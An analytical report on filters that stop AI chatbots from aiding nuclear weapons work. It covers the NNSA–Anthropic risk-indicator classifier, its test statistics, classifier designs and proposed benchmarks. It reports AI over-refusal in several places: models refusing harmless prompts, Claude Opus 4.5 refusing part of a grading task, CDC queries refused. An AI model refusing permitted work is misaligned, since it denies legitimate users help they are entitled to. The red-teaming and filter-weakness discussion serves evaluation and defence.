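Over-refusal can fall quickly from one model to the next. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the public ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.1 percent of the harmless prompts, and the later Claude 4 Opus refused 1.9 percent when allowed to reason first. The risk score, which measures how much harmful content a model gives in reply to the harmful prompts, rose from 13.0 to 24.8 out of 100 between the two models. The leaderboard's over-refusal scores cover models up to mid-2025. The military test and ROK-FORTRESS include somewhat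 newer models, such as GPT 5.2, but developers have replaced those too.

The language of a prompt also affects refusals. When Lee and colleagues translated the harmless prompts into Korean, refusals by models with private weights rose from 7.0 to 11.3 percent. When they also moved the setting to Korea, refusals rose to 14.7 percent. South Korea builds and exports reactors, so its engineers may get more unnecessary refusals than American engineers if the same pattern holds for technical questions.

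AI safety researchers run into refusals too. Lee and colleagues tried using Claude Opus 4.5 to grade other models' answers, but it completed only 77 percent of the grading and refused the rest. An arms control analyst who asks a model to assess a worrying document could also be refused.

### The missing nuclear benchmark

No public benchmark appears to isolate civilian nuclear questions. FORTRESS has 47 pairs of prompts on radiological and nuclear subjects and ROK-FORTRESS has 77, but the main results combine them with other topics. For five models with published weights, Knight and colleagues give an over-refusal score for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics together. The scores range from zero to 4.4 percent and are close to each model's overall score. Anyone could calculate a nuclear score from the public prompts, but with only 47, a single refusal would change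 it by about two percentage points.

NuclearQAv2 has plenty of civilian nuclear questions (750 yes-or-no, 206 numerical and 283 short-answer), but it measures accuracy. A refusal would presumably count as a wrong answer, so a low score could reflect either refusals or gaps in knowledge. A developer could run all the questions through its nuclear filter and treat every flag as a false positive. This would be a quick first check, though textbook questions should be the easiest for a filter to classify correctly.

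A better test would need harder questions from working specialists. It could follow the design of *RefusalBench* (2026), which put 141 biology research prompts to 19 AI models. A separate set of 15 prompts that models should refuse shows whether a model with few refusals is answering everything. The researchers published identifiers and results for those 15 but withheld the text. A nuclear version could collect ordinary questions from reactor operators, isotope producers, fusion researchers and inspectors, and most of them could be published safely.

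Nobody seems to have published complaints from nuclear professionals either, whether as a survey of how often chatbots refuse their questions or as a collection of examples. The filters may rarely bother them, or few of them may have relied on chatbots so far. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes the nuclear industry's adoption of language models as limited. In biology, Anthropic said it expected the safeguards on its model Fable 5 to frustrate legitimate users with many false positives. The lack of documented complaints is therefore weak evidence that the filters cause nuclear professionals few problems.

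### What the nuclear industry wants from AI

The nuclear industry's use of AI is growing. In August 2026 the startup Atomic Canyon began rolling out an assistant that helps nuclear plant workers search operating records and technical knowledge, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Major industry groups helped develop it, and the chipmaker Nvidia is investing in the company. Power companies want to get more out of existing plants, reopen closed ones and build new ones, but they are short of engineers.

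Licensing is another use for AI, because an application to build a reactor takes a great deal of technical writing. Microsoft has promoted language models for this work, and Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that it would use Microsoft's AI to streamline licensing. The Department of Energy has released a tool called PermitAI to speed up federal environmental permitting. AI agents can already prepare and run reactor simulations for design work.

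The department also has a multi-year partnership with Anthropic under the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in science. Anthropic aims to give government researchers access to Claude and to engineers who can build tools for them. It lists permitting reviews and nuclear technology research among the possible uses, and the work could reach all 17 national laboratories. The company has already introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore, where some scientists work on warheads and others on fusion energy. A filter tuned for anonymous public users would work badly for these researchers, so they would probably need separate settings.

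Over-refusal harms some users more than others. A student who is refused loses some time and finds a textbook. But a plant engineer who asks for a summary of past equipment failures could base a safety decision on incomplete information if the summary leaves out the sensitive-sounding parts without saying so.

### The case against AI in licensing

Some critics think language models should have no part in licensing nuclear plants. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, explore trade-offs between designs and communicate why the plant is safe. In their view, generating the documents with AI does not serve that purpose, and even a tiny mistake can have catastrophic consequences. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the federal government to prohibit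 generative AI in this work.

The institute supports its call with research from 2024 and 2025 on models' errors and invented facts. Models have improved a good deal since then but are still uneven. Yuchi and colleagues found that models did well on factual nuclear questions but much worse on calculations, which matter a great deal in a safety analysis. Companies reply that engineers will review every draft. The Sandia experiments give some reason for doubt, since a machine's wrong suggestions could mislead even trained classification reviewers.

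The argument about reasoning would hold even if models made no mistakes. Engineers who work out for themselves why a plant is safe learn things they may need in an emergency, and they could miss these lessons if they only approve a well-written draft. But a complete ban would also stop modest uses whose results an engineer can confirm in minutes, such as finding an old test report or checking that two chapters give the same figure. It seems better to have people write and defend the safety argument while AI helps them search and check.

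Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that licensing tools need access to sensitive nuclear data, and that poorly secured models could expose it to governments or groups that lack the knowledge to build weapons. A filter on a chatbot's answers would only partly protect this data, because a thief could steal the files from the AI company or the plant. Even if the filter works well, an operator that uploads security plans or unpublished enrichment designs needs strict limits on who can open them and where the AI company stores them.

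## Giving a company filter criteria without giving it secrets

A good filter needs knowledge from both the government and AI companies, but neither can simply give what it knows to the other. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories know best which nuclear questions would help a weapons program. They are not allowed to explain what they know to anyone without a clearance, and the no-comment rule stops them from even confirming that a published claim is correct. AI companies have records of how people ask about nuclear subjects, but they have to protect their users' privacy, and few users would want a weapons agency to read their chats.

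NNSA and Anthropic partly solved this problem between April 2024 and August 2025. Anthropic said the most challenging part of the project was bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company.

### From red teaming to a list of warning signs

NNSA began by testing Claude. According to Axios, Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, to prepare the model for government use. The testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run through February 2025.

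They worked in a Top Secret environment because a tester's question can be as sensitive as the model's answer. An official who typed a weapons secret into Anthropic's public chatbot would disclose it to the company. In a classified cloud, the official can ask freely and compare the answers with what the laboratories know. But the secrecy limits what the developer can learn from the tests. Anthropic told Axios it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests, but did not publish them.

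After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began working to reduce the risk as well as measure it. NNSA used what its testers had learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish possibly concerning conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could use. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then turned the list into a filter.

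The list is not public, but it can be "shareable" without being published. US law protects some unclassified nuclear information, such as security details at weapons plants, and an agency can give a document to a company on condition that the company doesn't share it. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said other companies could easily implement the tool. But an approach is easier to share than the list, and another developer would probably still need NNSA's agreement to get the indicators.

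### Checking the filter with invented conversations

Anthropic then had to check whether its filter agreed with NNSA's experts. Asking officials to grade the filter's results on real conversations would have exposed users' chats, and NNSA could not share its most revealing test questions with Anthropic.

NNSA and Anthropic solved this by using synthetic prompts, which are questions written or generated for the test. NNSA gave Anthropic some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop reports a total of more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the prompts' intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter in response to the agency's comments and repeated the cycle.

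This process lets each side contribute without sharing its confidential information. Officials see invented messages instead of a real user's chat history. Anthropic learns whether the experts agree with a label, which is much less sensitive than learning why. The process is also easy enough to repeat whenever the filter changes.

But the prompts can only cover topics that the two sides are able to discuss. An unclassified test cannot include a user who already has a real secret and wants help using it. Officials who see only invented messages also cannot notice a kind of question that real users ask but nobody thought to include. If Anthropic's staff and NNSA's experts overlook the same thing, repeated checking will not correct it.

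Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the prompts to train the filter as well as to test it, while Anthropic says it used them to validate and refine the filter. In both accounts, the developers changed the filter after seeing how it handled such prompts, so a high score on similar prompts partly reflects how well they corrected mistakes they had already found.

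### What an indicator leaves out

A classification guide can be exact because only people with clearances read its sensitive entries. It can state that a fact is open up to a certain level of detail and secret beyond it. An indicator that gave the same boundary would tell its readers where the secret begins, so officials have to word it more loosely. For example, an indicator might mention users who want "more technical detail than public histories give". (This wording is invented, since the real indicators are unpublished.)

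The company then has to decide how much detail is too much. If it reads the indicator broadly, it will flag historians and engineers, but a narrow reading may allow the requests that worried NNSA. The company can compare its reading with the officials' labels, but a few hundred examples leave many cases where sensible people could disagree.

Not knowing the reasons behind an indicator may hurt a company even more than not knowing the exact boundary. An expert who knows why a subject is dangerous can recognize the same danger in a new question, while someone who has only the indicator has to look for questions that resemble it. Knowing the reasons also lets a company tell when an indicator is out of date. Officials sometimes declassify information or decide that it no longer matters, and a company that doesn't know why it is flagging a subject could keep flagging it for years.

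Labels without reasons cause the most trouble in borderline cases. Suppose Anthropic invents a message in which an isotope producer asks about recovering uranium from used targets, and NNSA labels it concerning. The reason could be the material, the requested detail or the user's failure to name an employer. Without an explanation, the developers may guess the wrong reason and block many legitimate producers. A classification reviewer can ask the Office of Classification for a ruling, but Anthropic's staff can only ask for more labels and may never learn the rule.

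Indicators also cannot resolve cases that depend on who the user is. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reason to ask about dangerous diseases. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, describes how the company then worked with the agency and other partners to make the model suitable for its work. Better text criteria might not have helped, because the same questions could have been worrying from an anonymous user. Nuclear laboratories and isotope producers will probably need similar arrangements.

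Even full access to the classification guides would not give a company a ready-made filter, because the guides are for judging documents, not requests for help. NNSA wrote its indicators after watching how a chatbot responds to nuclear questions, so they probably suit conversations better than guide entries would. The indicators give the company less detail about secrets than the guides would, but they describe what a harmful request looks like.

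### Who can check the criteria

NNSA knows why it chose each indicator but does not see Claude's ordinary traffic. Anthropic sees the traffic and the list of indicators, but not the secrets behind the list. Independent researchers normally see none of these. If NNSA overlooked an important indicator, Anthropic might not realize it, and the public would have no way to find out.

Outsiders could check for false positives more easily than for missed weapons requests. Anyone can write harmless questions about reactors, medicine or arms control, and a company could let researchers run thousands of them through the filter and publish the results. Testing whether the filter catches dangerous requests requires a set of dangerous requests and someone qualified to label them, so only people with access to sensitive weapons information can do that part of the audit.

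The people who check the indicator list against the secret material do not all have to work for NNSA. Federal auditors, like those who checked the Energy Department's declassified documents in 1979, could do it and publish a short conclusion about whether the list is adequate. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but they would not be the officials who wrote the list.

Anthropic and NNSA could also say more about whom the filter is meant to stop without revealing any indicators. Anthropic's announcement refers to "bad actors" but does not specify whether that mainly means an amateur, a terrorist group or a government with its own engineers. An amateur needs help with nearly everything and may well mention a bomb, while an engineer in a state program might ask a narrow question that looks like ordinary industrial work, so a filter could be very good at catching the amateur and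 nearly useless against the engineer.

Publishing this much need not be dangerous. The Energy Department's public regulation, Part 1045, distinguishes between helping hostile states and helping terrorists when it describes what officials should consider. A company could likewise publish which users worry it, what kind of help would matter most, and how much a chatbot would have to add to public sources to cause concern. Outside experts could then judge whether the plan makes sense, even if they cannot check each item on the list.

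### Does it matter if Claude never learned any secrets?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and co-wrote the critique of AI in reactor licensing. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theater. According to AI Now's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

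Her argument is a good reason to interpret the red-teaming results carefully. If a model gives testers nothing dangerous, its safeguards may have worked, or it may not have been capable of producing anything dangerous. Safeguards that worked may also hold in a more capable model, but if the model only lacked the capability, its successor may be dangerous. A list of indicators based on tests of a weak model could also miss kinds of help that only a stronger one can give.

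The argument is less convincing as a case against having any filter, because people can reach classified conclusions without classified sources. Zhang and Henderson describe the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A paper design is still far from a working weapon, and Phillips had no nuclear material. But his case shows that keeping secret documents out of the training data does not guarantee that a model will never produce anything the government considers secret.

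Some secrets may already be in the training data because people have leaked them online, and a model may be able to give useful help with a weapon without using any secrets. The filter can also identify people who are seeking such help, which a company would want to know even if the model lacks the information to provide it.

Anthropic justifies the work by pointing to the growing ability of its models. In an October 2024 passage that Zhang and Henderson quote, the company recalled warning about a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, within two to three years. It now believed it was "substantially closer" to those risks. On that view, it makes sense to build and test a filter before a model needs one, because finding indicators, writing prompts and arranging access to officials all take time.

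That is a fair answer to the charge that the filter was unnecessary in 2025, but if the filter is for future models, NNSA has to keep testing them and revising the list as they improve. Otherwise, Anthropic would be protecting its strongest models with criteria based on tests of much weaker models.

### Other ways to share the criteria

A shareable list is one of several ways to put secret knowledge to work. The main alternatives differ in who learns what.

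| Arrangement | What the company learns | What the government sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareable indicators | General warning signs | Invented prompts and the filter's scores | Leaves out exact boundaries and reasons |
| Cleared company staff | Secrets, but only a few employees | Whatever the company may lawfully show | Staff cannot put the secrets into an ordinary filter |
| Access permit under Part 725 | Restricted Data on civil uses of nuclear energy | Nothing about users | Leaves out weapon design |
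| Filter run by the government | A verdict on each conversation | Users' conversations | Privacy and delay |
| Tests in a classified cloud | Summaries or general feedback | The model's answers to testers | No information about real users |

Anthropic already has some of what it would need to employ cleared staff. According to the court's order, the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. This allows the company to support classified projects, but each employee still needs a personal clearance and a reason to see the information. Nuclear secrets also have their own access rules, so a Top Secret clearance does not automatically give someone access to the classification guides.

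Even with access, these employees could not write what they had read into a filter on Anthropic's ordinary servers. A filter built from classified examples might itself be classified, and so might the instructions for adjusting it. The employees also could not explain to colleagues why one conversation was worse than another. They would be more useful as interpreters, who could tell NNSA which parts of the list cause the filter to make mistakes and warn colleagues, in general terms, about a misunderstood indicator. A few such employees could make the current arrangement work much better.

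The access permits that enrichment companies use, under Part 725 of the Energy Department's regulations, cover Restricted Data that applies to civil uses of nuclear energy. A permit might help an AI company decide how to treat questions about enrichment plants, but it would not give the company the weapon design information that is most important for a filter to recognize. Anything the company learned would also come with the same limits on use as other secrets.

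If the government ran the filter, it would not need to translate its criteria. The company would send in a conversation and get back a verdict. NNSA could use its full knowledge and update the filter the same day a guide changed. But the verdicts may reveal something about the criteria, so officials would still have to consider who receives them.

A larger problem is that the government would receive private conversations from people nobody suspects of anything. This would raise constitutional questions in the United States, and journalists and foreign users would have good reason to avoid the chatbot. A company could reduce the intrusion by sending only conversations that its own filter had flagged. NNSA would then help to clear people flagged by mistake, but it would never see the dangerous conversations that the filter missed.

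A filter can work without sending its results to the company that made it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes such a safeguard in Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies. The safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or change the model's behavior. Anthropic cannot see the scores. In the reverse arrangement, a government filter would run inside the company's data center, where it could scan conversations without passing them to officials. But the company would then have to guard a machine containing nuclear secrets, and the government would have to trust that nobody at the company could open it.

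Testing in a classified cloud avoids most of these problems because the model is moved to where the secrets are kept. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a Secret/Restricted Data cloud environment with Amazon Web Services. It presented this as part of modernizing its computer systems, but the environment could also be a practical place to test AI models against the classified information itself.

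These tests take time and have to be repeated for each new model. According to the court's order, Claude models on Pentagon systems are not updated like ordinary software. A new model completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each model before approving it. Public users may get several new models while officials are still testing an older one. The tests also examine what a model can do for skilled testers rather than what its users ask.

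NNSA could use a classified cloud to test the filter as well as the model. Officials could run the filter on prompts that contain real secrets and give Anthropic only the totals, such as how many prompts the filter missed in each broad subject. This would fill the main gap in the exchange of synthetic prompts without showing Anthropic the classified prompts. No public information suggests that NNSA has done this. Combining this testing with shareable indicators for daily use and a few cleared employees to interpret them would probably work better than any of the other arrangements alone.

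### The break with the federal government in 2026

All these arrangements need a government and a company willing to work together. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) describes the order as the culmination of an unusually public dispute over AI safeguards. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not the nuclear filter.

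The order reached NNSA within days. According to the court, the agency told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The court's order does not name the projects that stopped, but NNSA cannot red team Claude without using it. The broader science partnership that the department and Anthropic announced in December 2025 also depends on researchers using Claude.

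Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and the related Pentagon actions. Her ruling restored the situation as it stood on February 27, but agencies could still stop working with Anthropic for lawful reasons. Parts of the government kept talking to the company. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that in June the administration allowed selected companies and agencies to use Claude Mythos 5 after two weeks of federal restrictions.

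Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the Energy Department and other agencies had no legal authority for their orders to stop using Anthropic's products. But the ruling does not require NNSA to resume the nuclear work, because agencies may still lawfully end their contracts.

After the ruling, a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic is also challenging the designation in a separate case before a federal appeals court in Washington. Two of the three judges seemed skeptical of the company's position at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and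 the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the nuclear work has resumed. Anthropic can keep using the indicators it already has, so the break may not have affected the filter's daily operation. The more serious loss would be NNSA's help in testing new models, revising the indicator list and checking new prompts.

The government could protect this work from future disputes by separating it from the purchase of AI services. NNSA has an interest in preventing a public chatbot from helping with nuclear weapons whether or not the military uses the same company's models. A separate agreement could let officials keep testing models and sharing indicators during a contract dispute. It could also specify who may pause the work and for what reasons. If the agreement covered several developers, NNSA could keep learning how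 newer models handle nuclear questions during a dispute with one of them.

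## What the nuclear filter's test results show

Anthropic published test figures for its nuclear filter in August 2025 and does not appear to have published any since. The filter caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts in the test and flagged none of the benign ones. But the test was small and its examples were clear-cut, so the results are weak evidence of how often the filter would flag a real engineer's questions or miss a subtle request.

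### From a written list to a working filter

A developer can turn NNSA's written list of risk indicators into a filter in two main ways. The simpler is to give a general-purpose language model the list as instructions, along with a conversation, and ask how well the conversation matches the list. A developer can set this up in an afternoon and change the filter by editing the list. However, it is expensive to run because a large model has to read the instructions and the conversation every time.

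The other way is to train a smaller model on examples. The developer labels many conversations as concerning or benign, then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. The smaller model takes less computation to run, but the developer has to retrain it when the list changes. It can also learn accidental differences between the two groups. If all the concerning examples were blunt and all the benign ones polite, it might partly learn to detect bluntness.

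Anthropic has described the second method in detail for its filters against other weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out the steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. In the chemical weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
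2. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests that cover all the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Other programs multiply these examples by translating and rephrasing them.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations, which they get from contractors and not from users.
5. A language model trains on the whole collection until it can score new text.

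Sharma and colleagues first tried filters that worked from written instructions. They prefer trained filters, which can be much cheaper to run and let developers fix weaknesses systematically. They also found that rules about what to allow are essential for limiting over-refusal. A nuclear filter built only from warning signs would lack such rules, so a developer would also want to describe what reactor operators, isotope producers and arms inspectors normally ask. The areas that Part 1045 presumes open would be a reasonable first draft of those rules.

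Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that these rules matter a lot. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology filter on its model Fable 5 to describe benign uses in detail, asked a range of experts to comment, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the system then diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The original filter was deliberately broad, so a nuclear filter might have less room to improve.

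### A newer design that covers nuclear weapons

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system whose rules cover nuclear weapons along with chemical, biological and radiological ones. It has two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple filter that scores the exchange using numbers the chatbot's model computes internally as it writes an answer. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high, a small language model trained as a filter also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

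The probe can be oversensitive because the traffic it flags only goes to a second stage for another check. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The earlier system of Sharma and colleagues had raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

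Cunningham and colleagues also addressed the problem of harmful answers that begin harmlessly, which is common in nuclear subjects. A homework solution and a weapons procedure might open with the same paragraph on fission. If the developer labels the entire procedure as harmful, ordinary training makes the filter score the shared opening somewhat higher. Their training method gives little weight to passages where the probe detects no harm, so the score can stay low during the opening and rise when the content changes. The method also averages the score over consecutive words, so one alarming word is less likely to trigger a flag.

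Even so, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the trained language models did. An overall flag rate of 0.05 percent can hide a high rate of such mistakes in a single field. If one conversation in a thousand concerned a nuclear subject, a filter that flagged half of those conversations and nothing else would also have an overall flag rate of 0.05 percent, but nuclear engineers would find it unusable. A low overall rate means that the average user is rarely flagged, but specialists need a separate rate for their own subject.

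### What Anthropic has disclosed about the nuclear filter

Anthropic has not said whether the nuclear filter works from instructions or from training, or whether it is connected to the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts to train the filter, which suggests a trained model, but "train" can also loosely mean revising instructions.

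Anthropic has published the general procedure, the three percentages from the test and that the filter works in real time. It has not disclosed the underlying model, the score at which a conversation counts as concerning, the languages in the test or the number of prompts of each kind. It also calls the filter's input "queries", "conversations" and "exchanges" in different places, so it is unclear whether the filter reads only the user's question or the model's answer as well.

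Keeping some of this private is reasonable, and Sharma and colleagues also left out details of their system to protect its security. But disclosing the number of benign prompts in a test probably wouldn't help anyone get past the filter, and outsiders currently have to work it out from the percentages.

### The August 2025 test

The test used synthetic prompts that Anthropic generated from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked the results. Anthropic's short announcement reports only 96 percent accuracy "in preliminary testing". The longer account also reports a 94.8 percent detection rate, no false positives, and 96.2 percent of all labels correct. It says the set contained "hundreds" of prompts, and FedScoop says more than 300.

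These percentages are enough to estimate how many prompts were concerning. As the filter made no mistakes on benign prompts, all its wrong labels were missed concerning prompts. Wrong labels made up 3.8 percent of the whole set and 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts, so the concerning share of the set was

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

For a set of exactly 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

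| | Concerning prompts | Benign prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 208 | 0 | 208 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 81 | 92 |
| Total | 219 | 81 | 300 |

The real set was probably slightly larger. For example, a set of 316 prompts, made up of 231 concerning prompts (12 of which the filter missed) and 85 benign ones, would give all three published percentages after rounding. The difference in size would barely change the conclusions.

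The most impressive result, the absence of false positives, rests on only about 81 benign prompts. A filter that wrongly flags a few percent of benign conversations could classify all 81 correctly by chance. If its true false positive rate were 3.6 percent, the probability of that would be 0.964 to the 81st power, or about 5 percent. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would make the result less likely than that, so the test is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any false positive rate from zero to about 3.6 percent.

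Anthropic wrote that the result suggests the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". The test gives even weaker support for each of these groups than for benign users as a whole. If a third of the 81 prompts were medical, for example, the filter could still flag up to about 10 percent of medical questions.

The detection rate is more certain because the test included a larger number of concerning prompts. With 11 misses in 219, the true rate for prompts like these is probably between 91 and 97 percent. A person who needs help with a weapon would have to ask many questions, and catching any one of them would alert the company. But the filter's misses are unlikely to be independent. If it misses one question because the subject is unfamiliar or the wording is technical, it may well miss the next one too.

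The pattern of errors may also reflect where Anthropic set the threshold for flagging. If Anthropic chose the threshold after looking at these prompts, that choice partly explains the absence of false positives. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared filters. They set each filter's threshold so that the filter refused 0.1 percent of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filter caught harmful exchanges from a different source.

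The 96.2 percent accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that flagged everything would be 73 percent accurate on a set where 73 percent of the prompts are concerning. Nearly all real traffic is benign, so a filter that never flagged anything would almost always be right there.

### How rarity changes the results

Most people who talk to a chatbot about nuclear subjects have harmless reasons. The following illustration assumes that among a million nuclear conversations, 100 are concerning. This number is invented, because no company has published a real one. A filter with the detection rate from the test would catch about 95 of the 100. How many innocent people it flagged along with them would depend on the false positive rate:

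| False positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Precision | Benign test prompts needed, with no errors, to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 0.3% | About 81 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | About 30,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are concerning. At a false positive rate of 3.6 percent, which the test could not rule out, the filter would flag about 380 innocent conversations for each concerning one. Its precision on the synthetic test set would still be about 99 percent, because concerning prompts far outnumber benign ones there.

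At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about ten in eleven flags would still be false. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.01 percent. Anthropic's filter may be that accurate, but confirming it would take a test of about 30,000 benign prompts with no false positives.

The results depend heavily on the invented number of concerning conversations. If 1,000 of the million conversations were concerning, a filter with a 0.1 percent false positive rate would have a precision of about 49 percent rather than 9 percent. Limited evidence suggests that serious cases are rare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include biology and conventional weapons but nothing nuclear. But the company selected the most notable cases, and it might have good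 reasons not to publicize a nuclear one.

A filter with low precision can still be useful, but whether it is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag as well as on its test results. If a flag only leads to a second automated check, the company can tolerate a thousand false flags per million conversations. If each flag blocks an answer, the company refuses a thousand people with legitimate questions in order to stop 95.

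### What the invented prompts leave out

The test prompts were not a fair sample of the conversations the filter would see, though the calculations so far treat them as one. Anthropic describes them as "clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges" and says that real traffic proved more complex and surprising. A clear benign example might be a question about how a power station works. The specialists a filter is most likely to flag by mistake ask about recovering material from irradiated targets or the behavior of plutonium compounds. If the test had few such questions, the false positive rate for these specialists could be well above the statistical limit of 3.6 percent, which applies only to prompts like those in the test.

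The prompts were also not independent. Anthropic generated hundreds of them from a smaller number of NNSA examples, so some were probably variations on the same situation. If the 81 benign prompts came from only 20 different situations, a developer might learn little more from them than from 20 prompts. Twenty correct answers in a row are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14 percent.

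A related problem is that language models tend to write in a recognizable style. A generated message from a would-be bomb maker may state its purpose more plainly than any real one would, and a generated message from a student may be unusually likely to mention a class. Anthropic has not said which model wrote the prompts. If it was closely related to the model in the filter, the two might also have learned to associate similar features with weapons questions.

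NNSA both provided the indicators and checked the labels, so the test is a good measure of whether Anthropic's staff understood the indicators, but not of whether the indicators are the right ones, since a filter could score 100 percent with an incomplete list.

It would also help to know which subjects the roughly 11 misses concerned. If they were scattered across the subjects, the filter probably has a small weakness in each. But if most concerned one subject, such as producing weapons material, the filter could be poor at that subject and nearly perfect at the rest, and the average would not reveal this. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the breakdown, because it might show people where the filter is weak, but NNSA should have it.

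### What has appeared since August 2025

Nobody outside the partnership appears to have repeated the test. Outsiders would need the filter, the indicators and the prompts, and none of these is public. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group with which Anthropic promised to share its approach, runs a program on AI and nuclear risk. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on making nuclear threats can create "information and attention hazards", so the forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) covers a related subject, the security of civilian nuclear materials and plants, and summarizes preliminary research into whether AI could help people obtain material or sabotage a facility.

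Anthropic's later publications cover other dangers in much more detail. Its *System Card* (2026), released in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has long sections on chemical and biological risks and on cyberattacks, but none on nuclear risks. It also reports over-refusal tests in seven languages. The model refused none of the benign prompts on sensitive subjects when it ran without Anthropic's standing instructions, and 0.34 percent of them with the instructions it gets on the company's website. But Anthropic ran these tests without the additional filters it uses in practice, so the figures don't measure the nuclear filter's performance.

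The same document shows that Anthropic can publish more informative filter tests. Fable 5.1's cyber filter caught every harmful example in one evaluation, so that evaluation can no longer distinguish a good filter from a better one. Anthropic also tested the filter near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. The filter lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

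To test this distinction, Anthropic sampled real conversations about finding flaws and had a language model grade them in a way that protected users' privacy. It then reported how much of each kind the filter blocked. It did the same for purely defensive programming, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked much less of it than Fable 5, but more than two other recent models. A nuclear engineer would want the same comparison for reprocessing or isotope production.

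### A test for the overlap areas

A better nuclear test would focus on the subjects where civilian and weapons vocabulary overlap: enrichment, reprocessing, medical isotopes, inertial fusion, reactor simulation and arms control. For each subject, it would include benign and concerning conversations that use the same terms but differ in what the user wants and how detailed the answer is. The conversations should include the model's answers, and some should run for many turns.

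Working specialists should write the benign conversations, preferably from questions they asked in the past month. NNSA or laboratory staff would have to write the concerning ones and keep them sealed. Two experts would label every conversation separately before the filter scored it. The experts would sometimes disagree, or agree that the answer depends on who is asking. Labeling these conversations "concerning" or "benign" anyway would hide the hardest cases, so the test should report how many of them the filter flags without counting it as an error whether it flags them or not.

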